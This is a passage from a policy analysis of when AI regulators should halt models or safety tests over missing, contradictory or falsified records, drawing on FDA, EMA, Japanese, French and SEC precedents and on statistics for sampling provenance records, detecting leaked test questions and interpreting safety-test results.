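Stopping the tests would not recover the transcripts, and it would leave the regulator knowing even less about the model. It makes sense only if the testing itself is dangerous or unlawful. Medicine has a similar tool, the clinical hold, which stops a drug trial to protect its participants, but the virus questions involve no human participants.

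**Disregarding the result** means treating the model as if the test had never been run, much as US drug regulators can ignore studies from a laboratory they have disqualified. This avoids false reassurance without interfering with the developer's work. However, as with the hiring tool's bias test, it protects the public only where the law requires a valid test.

Requiring a supervised repeat of the tests gives the regulator the missing evidence. An outside evaluator would keep every transcript and choose new questions, since the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. The developer would have to supply the same version of the model, because a newer one might behave differently.

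The second result will rarely match the first exactly, since models do not always answer a question the same way. If the repeat produced 16 useful answers out of 500, the difference from the original ten could easily be due to chance. If it produced 40, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the regulator would have good reason to distrust the original test.

Repeating a safety test takes time and skilled staff, which regulators often lack. In the EU, the Commission can run its own tests only after a model's release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before release, so repeating a test under supervision at that stage depends on the developer's agreement.

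### Does stopping tests make people less safe?

Developers use tests to find dangers before their users do. If a regulator stops the tests but the model stays on sale, the dangers remain and the developer can no longer look for them. Developers also need tests to check their fixes. Under a ban on testing, Anthropic could not have measured how well its new filter blocked the bypass in June 2026.

A regulator could halt the tests and the product together, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) did with Cruise's driverless cars. This removes the immediate danger to users, but the developer still needs some way to test its repairs, or the suspension can never end. The DMV solved this by letting Cruise continue testing with safety drivers.

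Companies might also test less, or write less down, if a regulator could stop their whole testing programme over a missing file. California largely avoids the problem of reduced testing by requiring companies to complete a set number of test miles before they can deploy. Frontier developers in the US have no equivalent requirement, so the objection is much stronger for them.

Unreliable tests can be worse than none, because a false result might persuade a hospital to trust a system that it would otherwise have checked. But a regulator can prevent this without stopping the tests, by announcing that it does not accept the result.

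The best argument for letting a regulator stop laboratory tests is that the tests themselves can be dangerous. A developer that tests whether its model can break into computer networks should be able to show that the test environment is not connected to the internet. If it cannot, outsiders may be at risk as soon as the test starts, and repeating the test under supervision in the same environment would expose them again.

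The regulator's response should depend on which records are missing. If the developer has lost the transcripts, the regulator should ignore the result or have the test repeated. If the developer cannot show that the test is contained, or that the people in it agreed to take part, the regulator has good reason to stop that test until the developer can. The order could be narrow, such as requiring the developer to move the test to a disconnected network while its other safety work continues.

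## How do other industries suspend work when records cannot be trusted?

Regulators of medicines, cars, nuclear plants and shares can order suspensions when they distrust the underlying records, often without evidence that anyone was harmed. The closest model for AI is US drug regulation. Since 1991 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stopped reviewing a company's applications when it finds a pattern of unreliable data, and it resumes after an outside audit and a corrective plan. It can also halt a drug trial for lack of information and reject all data from a discredited laboratory. European authorities have suspended hundreds of medicines until their makers supply new studies. Much of this approach would suit AI safety tests, which a developer can usually repeat. It suits training data much less, because no new study can show where a data broker that has since closed got its profiles.

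### The FDA's Application Integrity Policy

FDA's policy grew out of a scandal over generic drugs. In July 1988, a House subcommittee began investigating generic manufacturers and FDA staff. According to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), investigators found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. Every company that had paid FDA staff had also submitted fraudulent data. When the agency found fraud in one application, it usually found more in that company's other applications, so it wanted a way to call all of a company's data into question at once.

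The FDA can use its Application Integrity Policy when a "pattern or practice" of misconduct gives it serious reason to doubt a company's data. The misconduct need not be fraud. The 1998 staff procedures for the policy count unreliable data as a wrongful act even if the cause was incompetence, negligence or poor procedures. In 1991 several companies asked the FDA to require proof that the applicant meant to deceive, but the agency refused because careless errors can make data just as unreliable.

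A company that bought data from five brokers and kept none of the contracts would probably fit this definition, but one that lost a single contract out of five probably would not, unless the loss revealed that it had no system for keeping them.

Once the FDA invokes the policy, its reviewers stop reviewing the science in the affected applications until the agency is satisfied that the data is reliable. The FDA's letter lists the applications and gives the company ten days to explain what it intends to do with each one. The suspension can cover one, several, or all of the company's applications. The FDA normally handles doubts about a single application in the ordinary review, unless they stem from a company-wide problem such as untrained staff.

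The freeze does not take existing drugs off the market. For those, the FDA has to start separate proceedings to withdraw approval, or seek a recall or new tests.

The agency can make an exception and keep reviewing a medicine that is a significant breakthrough, is medically necessary or has only one supplier. It also continues to process side-effect reports and label changes that protect patients, because freezing those would make existing drugs more dangerous.

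Some companies argued in 1991 that the policy in effect banned them from the market, which the FDA then had no statutory power to do, and that they should have a hearing first. The FDA replied that delaying a review does not require a hearing because it is neither a penalty nor a final decision. It can still approve the application later. That answer is reasonable if the delay lasts a few months, but much weaker if it lasts for years, because a generic drug can lose most of its value while competitors sell theirs.

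### How the FDA lifts the freeze

The company has to show that its data is reliable and that the problem won't recur. FDA expects it to:

- cooperate with the investigation;
- identify everyone who may have been involved and remove them from authority over matters the FDA regulates, though it need not dismiss them;
- review its own records with the help of a qualified outside consultant;
- write a corrective plan, which its chief executive or another top official signs;
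- withdraw doubtful applications and, if it wants to replace false data, submit a new application that identifies the false parts.

The consultant must send every report to the FDA and the company at the same time, so the company cannot soften the findings first. The FDA then does its own inspection of the company to check the consultant's conclusions. In 1991, one commenter cited a case in which a consultant had missed false statements. When the inspectors confirm that the company has finished the review and carried out its plan, the FDA lifts the freeze for all the affected applications together.

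The agency refused to set a timetable for these inspections, saying that timing depends on its priorities and on how quickly the company responds. A company that has done everything the policy asks may therefore still have to wait for an inspection.

The policy also gives companies little reason to report their own fraud. A commenter pointed out that a company gains nothing under the policy by reporting fraud in its files if it thinks the FDA is unlikely to find it. The FDA agreed that the incentive mattered but left the matter to its penalty policies. California's 2026 rules for driverless cars handle this better because they treat a company that admits to a gap more leniently than one that hides it.

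FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* shows how hard it can be to get the freeze lifted. A copy from August 2026 names 11 companies, five of which the FDA believes are out of business. Diagnostic Products Corporation got off the list in 18 months, but Hill Dermaceuticals took ten years, from October 2011 to December 2021. The FDA has added no company since Hill, so unless other companies have improved greatly, the agency seems to prefer other tools.

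### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug manufacturer, is the best-known company on the list. The FDA sent it a warning letter about its Paonta Sahib plant in June 2006, according to FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*. In September 2008 the FDA barred imports of 30 of Ranbaxy's generic drugs over poor manufacturing practices.

In February 2009, the FDA announced that the Paonta Sahib plant had falsified data and test results, and invoked the policy (FDA, 2009). The freeze applied to all applications that used the plant's data, including those for drugs that Ranbaxy made in the United States, but to no others. The FDA had no evidence that any of the drugs failed their quality specifications, and it advised patients to keep taking their medicines because stopping could endanger their health.

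Three years later Ranbaxy agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* describes how the company had backdated tests, submitted results for which no test samples existed, and failed to keep written records showing that it had made its drugs properly. Ranbaxy had to hire an outside expert to audit every application with data from the affected plants, withdraw any containing false data, and set up its own office of data reliability. According to FDA's *Department of Justice files consent decree of permanent injunction against Ranbaxy*, the agency would not resume its reviews until the company had met these conditions.

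By August 2012 Ranbaxy had withdrawn 27 applications (Gaffney, *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*, 2012). In May 2013 its US subsidiary pleaded guilty to felony charges, and the company agreed to pay $500 million: $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

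Sun Pharma, a competitor, completed its takeover of Ranbaxy in March 2015, but Paonta Sahib was still on the FDA's list in August 2026, more than 17 years after the freeze began. Sun may have found it easier to develop and test drugs at other plants than to clear this one. The FDA suspended Ranbaxy's Mohali plant for a shorter time, stopping it from making drugs for the US market in September 2013 and letting it resume in March 2017.

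The Paonta Sahib freeze had detailed release conditions from the start but still became nearly permanent. Clear conditions don't help much if the company loses interest in meeting them and the regulator has no duty to revisit its decision.

### Clinical holds

A clinical hold stops a drug trial. Before a company gives an unapproved drug to people, it sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which describes the drug, the earlier tests and the planned trial. The trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects.

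Under 21 CFR 312.42, the federal rule on clinical holds, the FDA can block a trial or suspend one that has started if the drug exposes people to an unreasonable risk, the doctors running the trial are not qualified, the brochure that informs them is misleading, or the file does not contain enough information to assess the risks. The FDA can therefore suspend a trial without evidence that the drug is dangerous if, for example, the company has lost the animal test records needed to show that the trial is safe enough to run.

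The rule sets out what happens next in unusual detail:

1. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the company before it issues the hold.
2. The official in charge of the review can impose the hold by telephone, with a brief explanation.
3. The company receives a full written explanation within 30 days.
4. The company sends a complete response to the issues and asks the FDA to lift the hold.
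5. The FDA must reply in writing within 30 days, either lifting the hold or keeping it, and give its reasons.

If the FDA imposes a hold on a trial on 1 March, it must send the full explanation by 31 March. If the company sends a complete response on 15 May, the FDA must reply by 14 June. The trial cannot restart just because the FDA misses that deadline, so delay at the agency does not expose patients to unchecked risks.

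The company can appeal, and the FDA can declare the file inactive after a year on hold. If the file stays inactive for five years, the agency can start proceedings to terminate it. The EU's power to suspend real-world tests of AI systems has none of these deadlines.

The main weakness is that the 30 days begin only once the FDA considers the company's response complete, and the two sides can argue about that for months.

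During a hold, the company cannot recruit anyone new, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. Some patients would be worse off if they stopped suddenly.

### Laboratories whose results the FDA rejects

Before a drug reaches people, laboratories test it in animals and cell cultures. According to FDA's *Disqualification*, the agency can disqualify a laboratory only if it proves that the laboratory broke the rules for running and recording these studies, that this damaged the studies' validity, and that a milder measure, such as a warning, would not be enough. The laboratory can have a hearing first.

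After the FDA disqualifies a laboratory, it may presume that any study by that laboratory is unacceptable, including studies from before the order. A drug company that relies on one of them may have to show that the laboratory's faults did not affect it. If the company cannot, the FDA ignores the study, which can be a reason to withdraw a drug it has already approved.

A company must still submit results from a disqualified laboratory if another rule requires it to. Otherwise it could use the disqualification to hide an alarming result. A rule for AI evaluations would need the same provision, because an unfavorable safety result may be correct even if the evaluator was careless.

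A disqualified laboratory can apply for reinstatement by describing how it has corrected its faults, and the FDA can inspect it before deciding. The agency has no deadline for doing so. It can also reject a single study without disqualifying the laboratory.

In May 2025 the FDA wrote to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link and a testing institute of Soochow University, that had tested the safety of medical devices for manufacturers seeking to sell in the US. The agency had found that they submitted false or otherwise invalid data, some of it copied from other studies, and said it would reject all data from all their studies until they addressed the problem.

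Mid-Link did not say whether its other studies had similar anomalies, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA concluded that it had "no reason to believe" that any of the company's data was reliable, and declined its request for a meeting. An April 2026 copy of the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* shows that the agency was still rejecting data from both laboratories.

These letters were much quicker than a disqualification, but they meant that an honest manufacturer that had paid Mid-Link for a good study would have to pay another laboratory to repeat it. The FDA says manufacturers should check their contractors' results before submitting them. Similar checking is also the best available answer for the hiring company, which could have asked the broker where it got its profiles while the broker was still in business.

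### European medicines with unreliable studies

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has recommended taking medicines off the market because of one laboratory's records. The records came from bioequivalence studies, which show that a generic medicine releases the same amount of its active substance into the body as the original. Typically, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both medicines at different times, and researchers compare the levels in their blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two levels must normally lie between 80% and 125%.

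According to the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *GVK Biosciences*, the agency examined more than 1,000 forms and strengths of medicines in January 2015 (counting a 10 mg and a 20 mg tablet separately), after an inspection raised concerns about studies of them by GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad. In May 2015, after companies asked it to reconsider, the EMA recommended suspending around 700. Around 300 stayed on the market because their makers had enough data from other sources. The EMA found no evidence that the studies had led to harm or to medicines that did not work, and countries could keep a medicine on sale if patients had no suitable alternative.

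The European Medicines Agency (EMA) used the same approach against Synchron Research Services, another Indian contract laboratory (EMA's *Synchron Research Service*), and then against Synapse Labs in Pune. Inspectors at Synapse found irregular study data, inadequate documentation and poor computer systems for managing data. In July 2023 Spain's medicines agency asked for a Europe-wide review. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) reported in December that the review had covered more than 400 medicines and found enough data from other sources to support only about 35. For the rest, the EMA recommended that countries suspend those already on the market and refuse new applications that relied solely on Synapse's data.

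Some companies asked for a re-examination, which spared one more medicine from suspension in March 2024. The European Commission made the result binding in every member state on 24 May 2024, about ten months after the review began. According to EMA's *Synapse*, national authorities can delay the suspension of a medicine their country considers critical for up to two years, but the company must submit new bioequivalence data within one year.

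To have the suspension lifted, a company has to provide other data showing that its medicine is bioequivalent. It can hire a different laboratory and run the study again. It doesn't have to repair Synapse's records or explain what went wrong there.

A generic medicine is on sale only because a study showed that it matches the original. If the study is worthless, the company never met the condition for selling it, even if nobody has found that the medicine failed. Leaving all the medicines on sale would also favour companies that chose the cheapest laboratory over those that paid for a careful one. There is still a good objection to suspending so many medicines, because patients have to switch products and companies that falsified nothing have to pay for new studies.

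### Daihatsu's cars

Japan's transport ministry applied similar reasoning to the carmaker Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary. After a whistleblower's report, Daihatsu admitted in April 2023 that it had cheated in side-impact crash tests on cars for export. On 20 December, an outside committee reported 174 irregularities in 25 types of test, affecting 64 models, some of them no longer in production and some sold under other brands. In some crash tests, Daihatsu had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own sensors.

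Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models that day, and the ministry told it to keep them off sale until officials confirmed that each met the safety standards. The ministry then released the cars in batches: five models on 19 January 2024, ten more on 30 January, and the last ones in April. It revoked the approval of three small trucks. Daihatsu promised to compensate more than 400 suppliers for lost work.

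Releasing car models one at a time let Japan's ministry return safe cars to the road without waiting for the most difficult cases. The FDA instead lifts its policy for all of a company's affected applications at once. The FDA's approach makes sense if the doubt is about the company's honesty, while the Japanese approach is better if each product can pass its own test.

### A reactor part at Fessenheim

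On 18 July 2016, France's nuclear safety authority (ASN) suspended the test certificate of a steam generator at the Fessenheim 2 reactor, which was already shut down. The Creusot forge, owned by the nuclear company Areva, had not made a large steel ring in the generator as described in the file sent to the ASN. It had cut too little from the end of the steel ingot, which could have left a weaker, carbon-rich area in the ring.

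The reactor could not run without the certificate. The operator, EDF, could not change how the forge had made the ring, so it supplied new evidence that the ring was still strong enough to be safe. The ASN accepted this evidence and restored the certificate on 12 March 2018, after almost 20 months.

### Trading suspensions

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without a hearing if it believes investors need protection. It often does so because public information about the company is inadequate or inaccurate. In March 2020, investors who wanted shares in the video-call company Zoom bought shares in an unrelated company, Zoom Technologies, which had published no financial reports since 2015. The SEC suspended trading in Zoom Technologies from 26 March to 8 April.

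In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court enforced the ten-day limit on SEC trading suspensions. The SEC had stopped trading in one company's shares for more than a year with a series of ten-day orders, and the Court ruled that it could not keep renewing an order on the same grounds. A regulator with a limit like this has to find better evidence or end the suspension. Ten days is long enough to warn investors, but an audit of an AI developer's records would take much longer.

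A ten-day suspension can also keep a company without proper records out of normal trading for much longer than ten days. If its shares trade outside the main exchanges, a broker normally cannot resume quoting prices for them until the broker has filed current information about the company with FINRA, the brokers' regulatory body.

### The seven models compared

| Model | Trigger | Who checks | Who pays | Time limit | Release condition |
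|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, Application Integrity Policy | Pattern or practice of unreliable data | Outside consultant, then the FDA | The company | None | Audit and corrective plan completed |
| FDA, clinical hold | Risk to participants, or too little information to judge it | FDA | The company running the trial | None, but the FDA must answer a complete response in 30 days | Company corrects the fault or satisfies the FDA |
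| FDA, laboratory disqualification | Rule-breaking that damaged studies, where milder action would fail | FDA | The laboratory, and clients who must replace studies | None | Laboratory shows that future studies will follow the rules |
| EMA, Synapse | Unreliable bioequivalence studies | EMA committee | Companies selling the medicines | None; critical medicines can have up to two years' delay | New data showing bioequivalence |
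| Japan, Daihatsu | Falsified safety tests | Transport ministry | Daihatsu | None; lasted about four months | Each model meets the standards |
| France, Fessenheim 2 | Part not made as described in its file | ASN | EDF | None; lasted almost 20 months | Evidence that the part is strong enough |
| SEC, trading suspension | Inadequate or inaccurate public information, among other grounds | SEC; FINRA before brokers resume quotes | Shareholders, who cannot sell | Ten business days | Order expires; some shares also need a new filing |

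Only the SEC's order expires automatically. The clinical hold comes closest to that, because the regulator has to answer the company within a fixed time. The regulator does not pay for the new evidence in any of the seven cases.

### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator could copy the FDA's arrangement for outside audits almost unchanged when a developer has to repeat its safety tests. The developer would pay the evaluator, who would send the results to the regulator and the developer at the same time. The regulator would then check a sample itself, because evaluators are businesses that want to be hired again.

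Tracing one bad source through many products is harder. The FDA could find the applications that used Paonta Sahib's data, and the EMA could list the medicines that Synapse had tested, because regulators already hold the applications and each one identifies the studies behind it. In the EU, providers of high-risk AI systems will keep their own data records and hand them over only on request. If an authority learned that a broker had sold stolen profiles to 50 companies, it would have to ask every provider that might have bought them.

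The exceptions for essential medicines would matter for some AI systems. A hospital might depend on a tool that detects strokes on brain scans and have no replacement ready. The EMA's solution would suit this case, because the hospital could keep using the tool for a limited period while the developer produces new evidence by an earlier deadline. The hiring tool would not qualify, because employers can read CVs themselves.

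The FDA's main threat under its Application Integrity Policy is to stop reviewing a company's application, which works because the company cannot sell the drug without approval. The same threat would not work on most AI developers, because they need no approval before release. California's insurance regulator can use this kind of pressure because insurers need its permission to change their rates. Where developers need no such permission, an AI regulator would have to order a halt, as Japan's transport ministry did with Daihatsu.

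### Why training data is different

A company can repeat a bioequivalence study because it still has the drug's formulation and can recruit new volunteers. A developer can also repeat safety tests on an AI model if it has kept the version it tested. But AI test results go out of date much sooner, because a drug company makes the same tablet for years, while an AI developer may update its model every few weeks.

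Training data may be impossible to reconstruct. The hiring company's broker has closed, and many of the web pages a developer collected text from may have changed or disappeared. If a regulator demanded the original records, as a strict reading of the Application Integrity Policy might suggest, some models could never return to use.

Bad data also affects an AI system differently from a drug. When Synapse's studies turned out to be unreliable, the companies could discard them without changing the tablets, because the false data was only in the application. The broker's 300,000 profiles helped shape the hiring tool itself, so deleting them would not change how it ranks applicants.

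Retraining removes that influence, and the hiring company could do it fairly cheaply with the 600,000 profiles it can account for. Retraining a frontier model could take months and cost its developer hundreds of millions of dollars. A condition that modestly inconveniences one company could therefore amount to a permanent ban for another.

Fessenheim is the best precedent for a model that its developer cannot afford to retrain. EDF could not change how the steel ring had been made, so it showed that the ring was strong. A developer could likewise run new tests to show that its model is safe and does not discriminate, whatever data it was trained on.

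But this would settle only part of the problem. The ASN wanted to know whether the ring would hold, which new evidence about the steel could show. No test of the hiring tool's behaviour can show that the broker had a right to sell people's career histories. To resolve this, the company would have to find the missing contract, get permission from the people concerned, or stop using their data. A regulator that accepted good test results as a complete answer would in effect let companies keep whatever data they had taken, as long as the product worked well.

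## What evidence should start a suspension, and what should end it?

A regulator should suspend a system quickly if its developer refuses to hand over records or seems to have falsified them. When records are missing, contradictory or thin, a warning with a deadline is usually enough, unless a failure could cause severe harm. Reviewers can check very large datasets by sampling records and searching for copied text, but they cannot reliably tell from a finished model which data its developer used. The condition for lifting a suspension should depend on what is missing, because a developer can usually repeat a lost safety test within weeks but may never find out where old training data came from.

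### Wrongful halts and missed dangers

A regulator can err by stopping a sound system or by leaving a dangerous one running. Suppose that stopping a sound hiring tool costs employers and the vendor €1 million a month, and that a biased tool costs the applicants it wrongly rejects €4 million a month. If p is the probability that the tool is biased, a halt is worthwhile when 4p > 1 − p, or when p is above 20%. For a model that could help criminals shut down hospitals, leaving a dangerous version running might do 99 times as much harm as stopping a safe one, so a probability of danger above 1% would be enough. For a stroke detector, stopping a good tool could hurt as many patients as leaving a faulty one running, so the regulator would need a probability above 50% that the tool is faulty.

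Some triggers change this probability much more than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hiring tools are seriously biased, and 60 of those 100 lack data records, as do 360 of the 900 sound tools. A tool without records then has a 60 in 420 (14%) chance of being biased. If the vendors of ten biased tools and nine sound ones falsified their records, a tool with falsified records has a 10 in 19 (53%) chance. These figures are invented, but missing records are probably weak evidence in practice too, because they are so common. *AIBoMGen* (2026) notes that organisations struggle to assemble the documentation that regulators now expect.

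The harm a halt causes also depends on its length, so a regulator that can finish its review in two weeks can reasonably act on weaker evidence than one that needs six months.

### The five triggers

A company may have no records because it was careless, because it deleted them under data protection rules, or because it got rid of them to avoid embarrassment. The regulator often can't tell which, so it should ask how soon the company can replace the evidence. If the hiring company has lost its bias test, it can run a new one in a few days, and a halt in the meantime would achieve little.

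Contradictory records often result from a mistake. Suppose the documentation for a hiring tool lists 4 May as the date version 3 passed its bias test, but the logs show that engineers finished version 3 on 9 May. Someone may have mistyped a date, or the company may have tested version 2 and claimed the result for version 3. The regulator can have employers go back to version 2 until the company explains, which protects applicants with very little disruption.

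A company suspended for refusing access can end the suspension at any time by handing over the files, so a wrongful suspension need not last long. If refusing were safer than handing over bad records, companies with bad records would have reason to refuse. Companies can fairly object that test transcripts may contain trade secrets or personal data. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, suggest redacting such material and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. A company that also rejects this arrangement has a weak case for withholding its files.

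Falsification casts doubt on everything else the same people recorded, so the regulator cannot just set one result aside. Signs of falsification can be misleading, though. For example, hundreds of identical test answers may look copied, but a model that always gives its most likely answer will repeat itself. The regulator should copy the original files before it announces a suspension, because someone who falsified records might also delete them.

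Records are too thin when they exist but cannot support the claim. For example, a developer might report 0% harmful answers without giving the number of attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that this figure does not establish that there were no failures. It could mean no failures in 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 14%, or four failures in 1,000 attempts, rounded down.

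Restricting a system to its existing users makes sense when they depend on it, or when the harm grows with the number of users. It would do little about the hiring tool, because existing customers would keep using it to reject applicants.

| Trigger | A warning is enough if | Existing users can keep the system if | Halt it for everyone if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | The developer can soon replace them and nobody has seen harm | They have no alternative and it has worked well for them | A failure could be severe and no other evidence shows that the system is safe |
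| Contradictory records | The conflict does not affect a safety result | The conflict affects only a new version, and they can stay on the old one | Nobody can tell which version passed a critical test |
| Refusal of access | The dispute is about the scope of the request, and a judge can settle it in days | Stopping would endanger them | The company ignores a clear and lawful request |
| Signs of falsification | One minor result looks odd and the company hands over the raw files at once | Independent evidence shows that the system works | The suspect records support a safety claim |
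| Thin records | The developer withdraws the claim or runs more tests | More users would mean more harm | Outside tests contradict the claim and a failure could be severe |

### Reading the documentation

Reviewers usually start with the technical documentation because it is the quickest material to read. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models could help with this review. They had a language model write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems, with about two-thirds intended to show violations of the EU's AI Act. Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act.

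The experts' comments point to these typical flaws:

- **Risk management (Article 9):** The provider does not keep assessing risks after release, leaves monitoring to users and overlooks vulnerable people.
- **Data (Article 10):** The provider knows about gaps or bias in its data but does too little about them and gives poor reasons.
- **Logs (Article 12):** The system does not record the intermediate steps of its decisions, and the provider blames performance or privacy.
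- **Human oversight (Article 14):** Users have no stop button or clear information about risks.
- **Robustness and security (Article 15):** The provider has no continuous monitoring or technical fallback.

One excerpt described a system that warns of traffic hazards. Outlying neighbourhoods had 35% of the city's roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports in the training data, and the system underestimated the risks there. The provider disclosed all this and warned its users. The experts scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3.

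One language model invented the documentation and another summarized its flaws from the experts' comments, so real files may have different faults. For example, real companies are probably less open about their gaps.

Marino and colleagues then asked ten language models to rate the same excerpts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120. Others were too lenient. For example, o3 mini rated 54% of excerpts higher than the experts did and less than 2% lower. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but reduced its overall agreement with the experts. The experts also disagreed with each other, with one excerpt about credit scoring receiving ratings of 1, 5 and 5.

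Newer models probably do better. But a person or model that reads only the documentation can judge only what the company wrote. The traffic company's file mentioned detailed records of where its data came from, but a reviewer would still have to ask for them. Companies could also learn to write documentation that language models rate highly. A regulator could sensibly use a model to decide which of 500 files to examine first, but not to decide which system to suspend.

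### Rebuilding provenance from contracts and logs

The hiring company cannot ask its broker, which has closed, where the 300,000 profiles came from, but the purchase probably left records. Reviewers can look for invoices, bank payments, emails with the broker's sales staff and the log of the original download. The liquidator may have kept the broker's contracts with suppliers, and other customers may have bought the same file with better paperwork.

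*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) is a useful guide to what the rebuilt file should contain. The file should list each source, how and under what licence the developer collected the data, how the developer filtered it, which version went into training, and which tests justified the release. Training logs help to connect these steps because they record which files the training run actually read.

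Rebuilt records should show when they were rebuilt and the evidence for each entry, so that nobody mistakes them for originals. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) suggests that a language model can help recover some missing provenance, but warns that the model may invent a source or confirm what the company hopes to find. Reviewers should treat the model's suggestions as leads until they find supporting documents.

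This method works well for large datasets that have few sources, since one contract can cover 300,000 profiles. It works much less well for web text, which may come from millions of sites. A collection log can show the address and date of every page, but not whether the site had the right to publish it.

### Sampling the records

One reviewer spending five minutes on each profile would need about 40 years to check all 900,000. A random sample is much quicker. If 1% of the profiles are untraceable, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299 profiles.

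| Share of untraceable records | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The size of the dataset hardly matters, so a sample of 299 works as well for 900 billion documents as for 900,000 profiles.

Failing a company over a single missing record, as China's standard does, can be unfair. A company that can trace 99.9% of its records would still fail a check of 299 about 26% of the time. If reviewers instead check 1,000 records and allow up to four missing ones, they catch a company missing 1% of its records about 97% of the time and wrongly fail the 99.9% company less than 1% of the time.

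Sampling often misses small batches. If 300 stolen profiles are hidden among the 900,000, a sample of 299 has less than a 10% chance of including even one. Reviewers should also list every batch and check the paperwork for each. They should draw both the list and the sample from the files that the training run read, not from the purchase records.

### Searching for leaked test questions

A model that saw the test questions during training may score well without the ability the test measures. If the developer still has the training data, reviewers can search it for the questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a search index for 46 terabytes of text. This took one computer 50 days, and would take 75 computers 19 hours. They estimate that 1,500 computers could index the whole of Common Crawl, a public archive of about 1,000 terabytes of web pages, in 19 hours.

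A question counted as leaked if at least 80% of its 50-character passages appeared in the text. By this measure, 40% of the sampled questions from SQuAD, a reading test, and 28% of those from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had leaked into one large training dataset. Some matches included the question but not the answer, and a few were coincidences.

The search finds only exact copies. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that rewording a question can often get it past such filters. *IronLLM* (2026) also searched by meaning, but only in the data used for later fine-tuning. It searched the main training data for matching five-word sequences, presumably because searching all of it by meaning would have taken too much computing.

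Suppose reviewers find that a share c of a test leaked. If the model answers every leaked question correctly and has a true accuracy of a on the rest, its observed score is c + (1 − c) × a. Therefore:

a = (observed − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If a model scored 82% on a test with 20% leaked questions, and it got every leaked question right, its accuracy on the other questions was (0.82 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 77.5%. If the pass mark was 80%, the leak could explain why it passed.

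This is the worst case, because a model does not learn the answer to every question it has seen. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) trained two models on the answers to half of a set of programming tasks and compared their scores with copies trained on the other half. Having seen the answer raised accuracy by only 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and the advantage remained when Singh reworded the tasks. If leaked questions gave the hypothetical model the same advantage, its score without the leak would be between 79.9% and 81.4%. Real leaks could have a larger effect, since a popular question and its answer may appear on hundreds of websites.

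A regulator should avoid these corrections if it can. If the developer kept the result for each question, reviewers can instead remove the leaked questions and score the rest.

Without the training data, reviewers have to test the model itself for signs that it has seen a text, such as unusual confidence in the next word. These tests are too unreliable to start or end a suspension. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried three methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%). *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used a method that needs much more computation because it trains extra models for comparison. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, this method would identify the training text less than 70%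 of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Checking and rerunning the safety tests

If a system fails each test run independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such runs, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, the limit is about 3/n, a shortcut that, according to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), rests on classical statistics.

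With 300 clean runs, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If only 200 of them have usable logs, it rises to 3/200, or 1.5%. A developer that promised a failure rate below 1% can no longer support that promise until it adds another 100 clean runs with complete logs.

This calculation assumes that the logs went missing by chance. If someone deleted the log of a single failed run, the limit for all 300 runs would be about 1.6%, and more such deletions would raise it further. Reviewers should find out why the logs are missing before they accept the remaining 200. They should also check that the runs were varied enough, because 300 versions of the same question provide much less evidence than 300 different questions.

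Testing is a poor way to rule out rare disasters. To show that a model helps an attacker less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that current safety tests are adequate for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. For such harms, a lost log makes little difference because the complete logs would not have proved much either. A regulator that required this proof would have to suspend every model.

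Skilled testers can partly make up for a small number of tests. Kaur considers a team whose attack would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack by this team is as strong evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 harmless answers to standard test questions are that its harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

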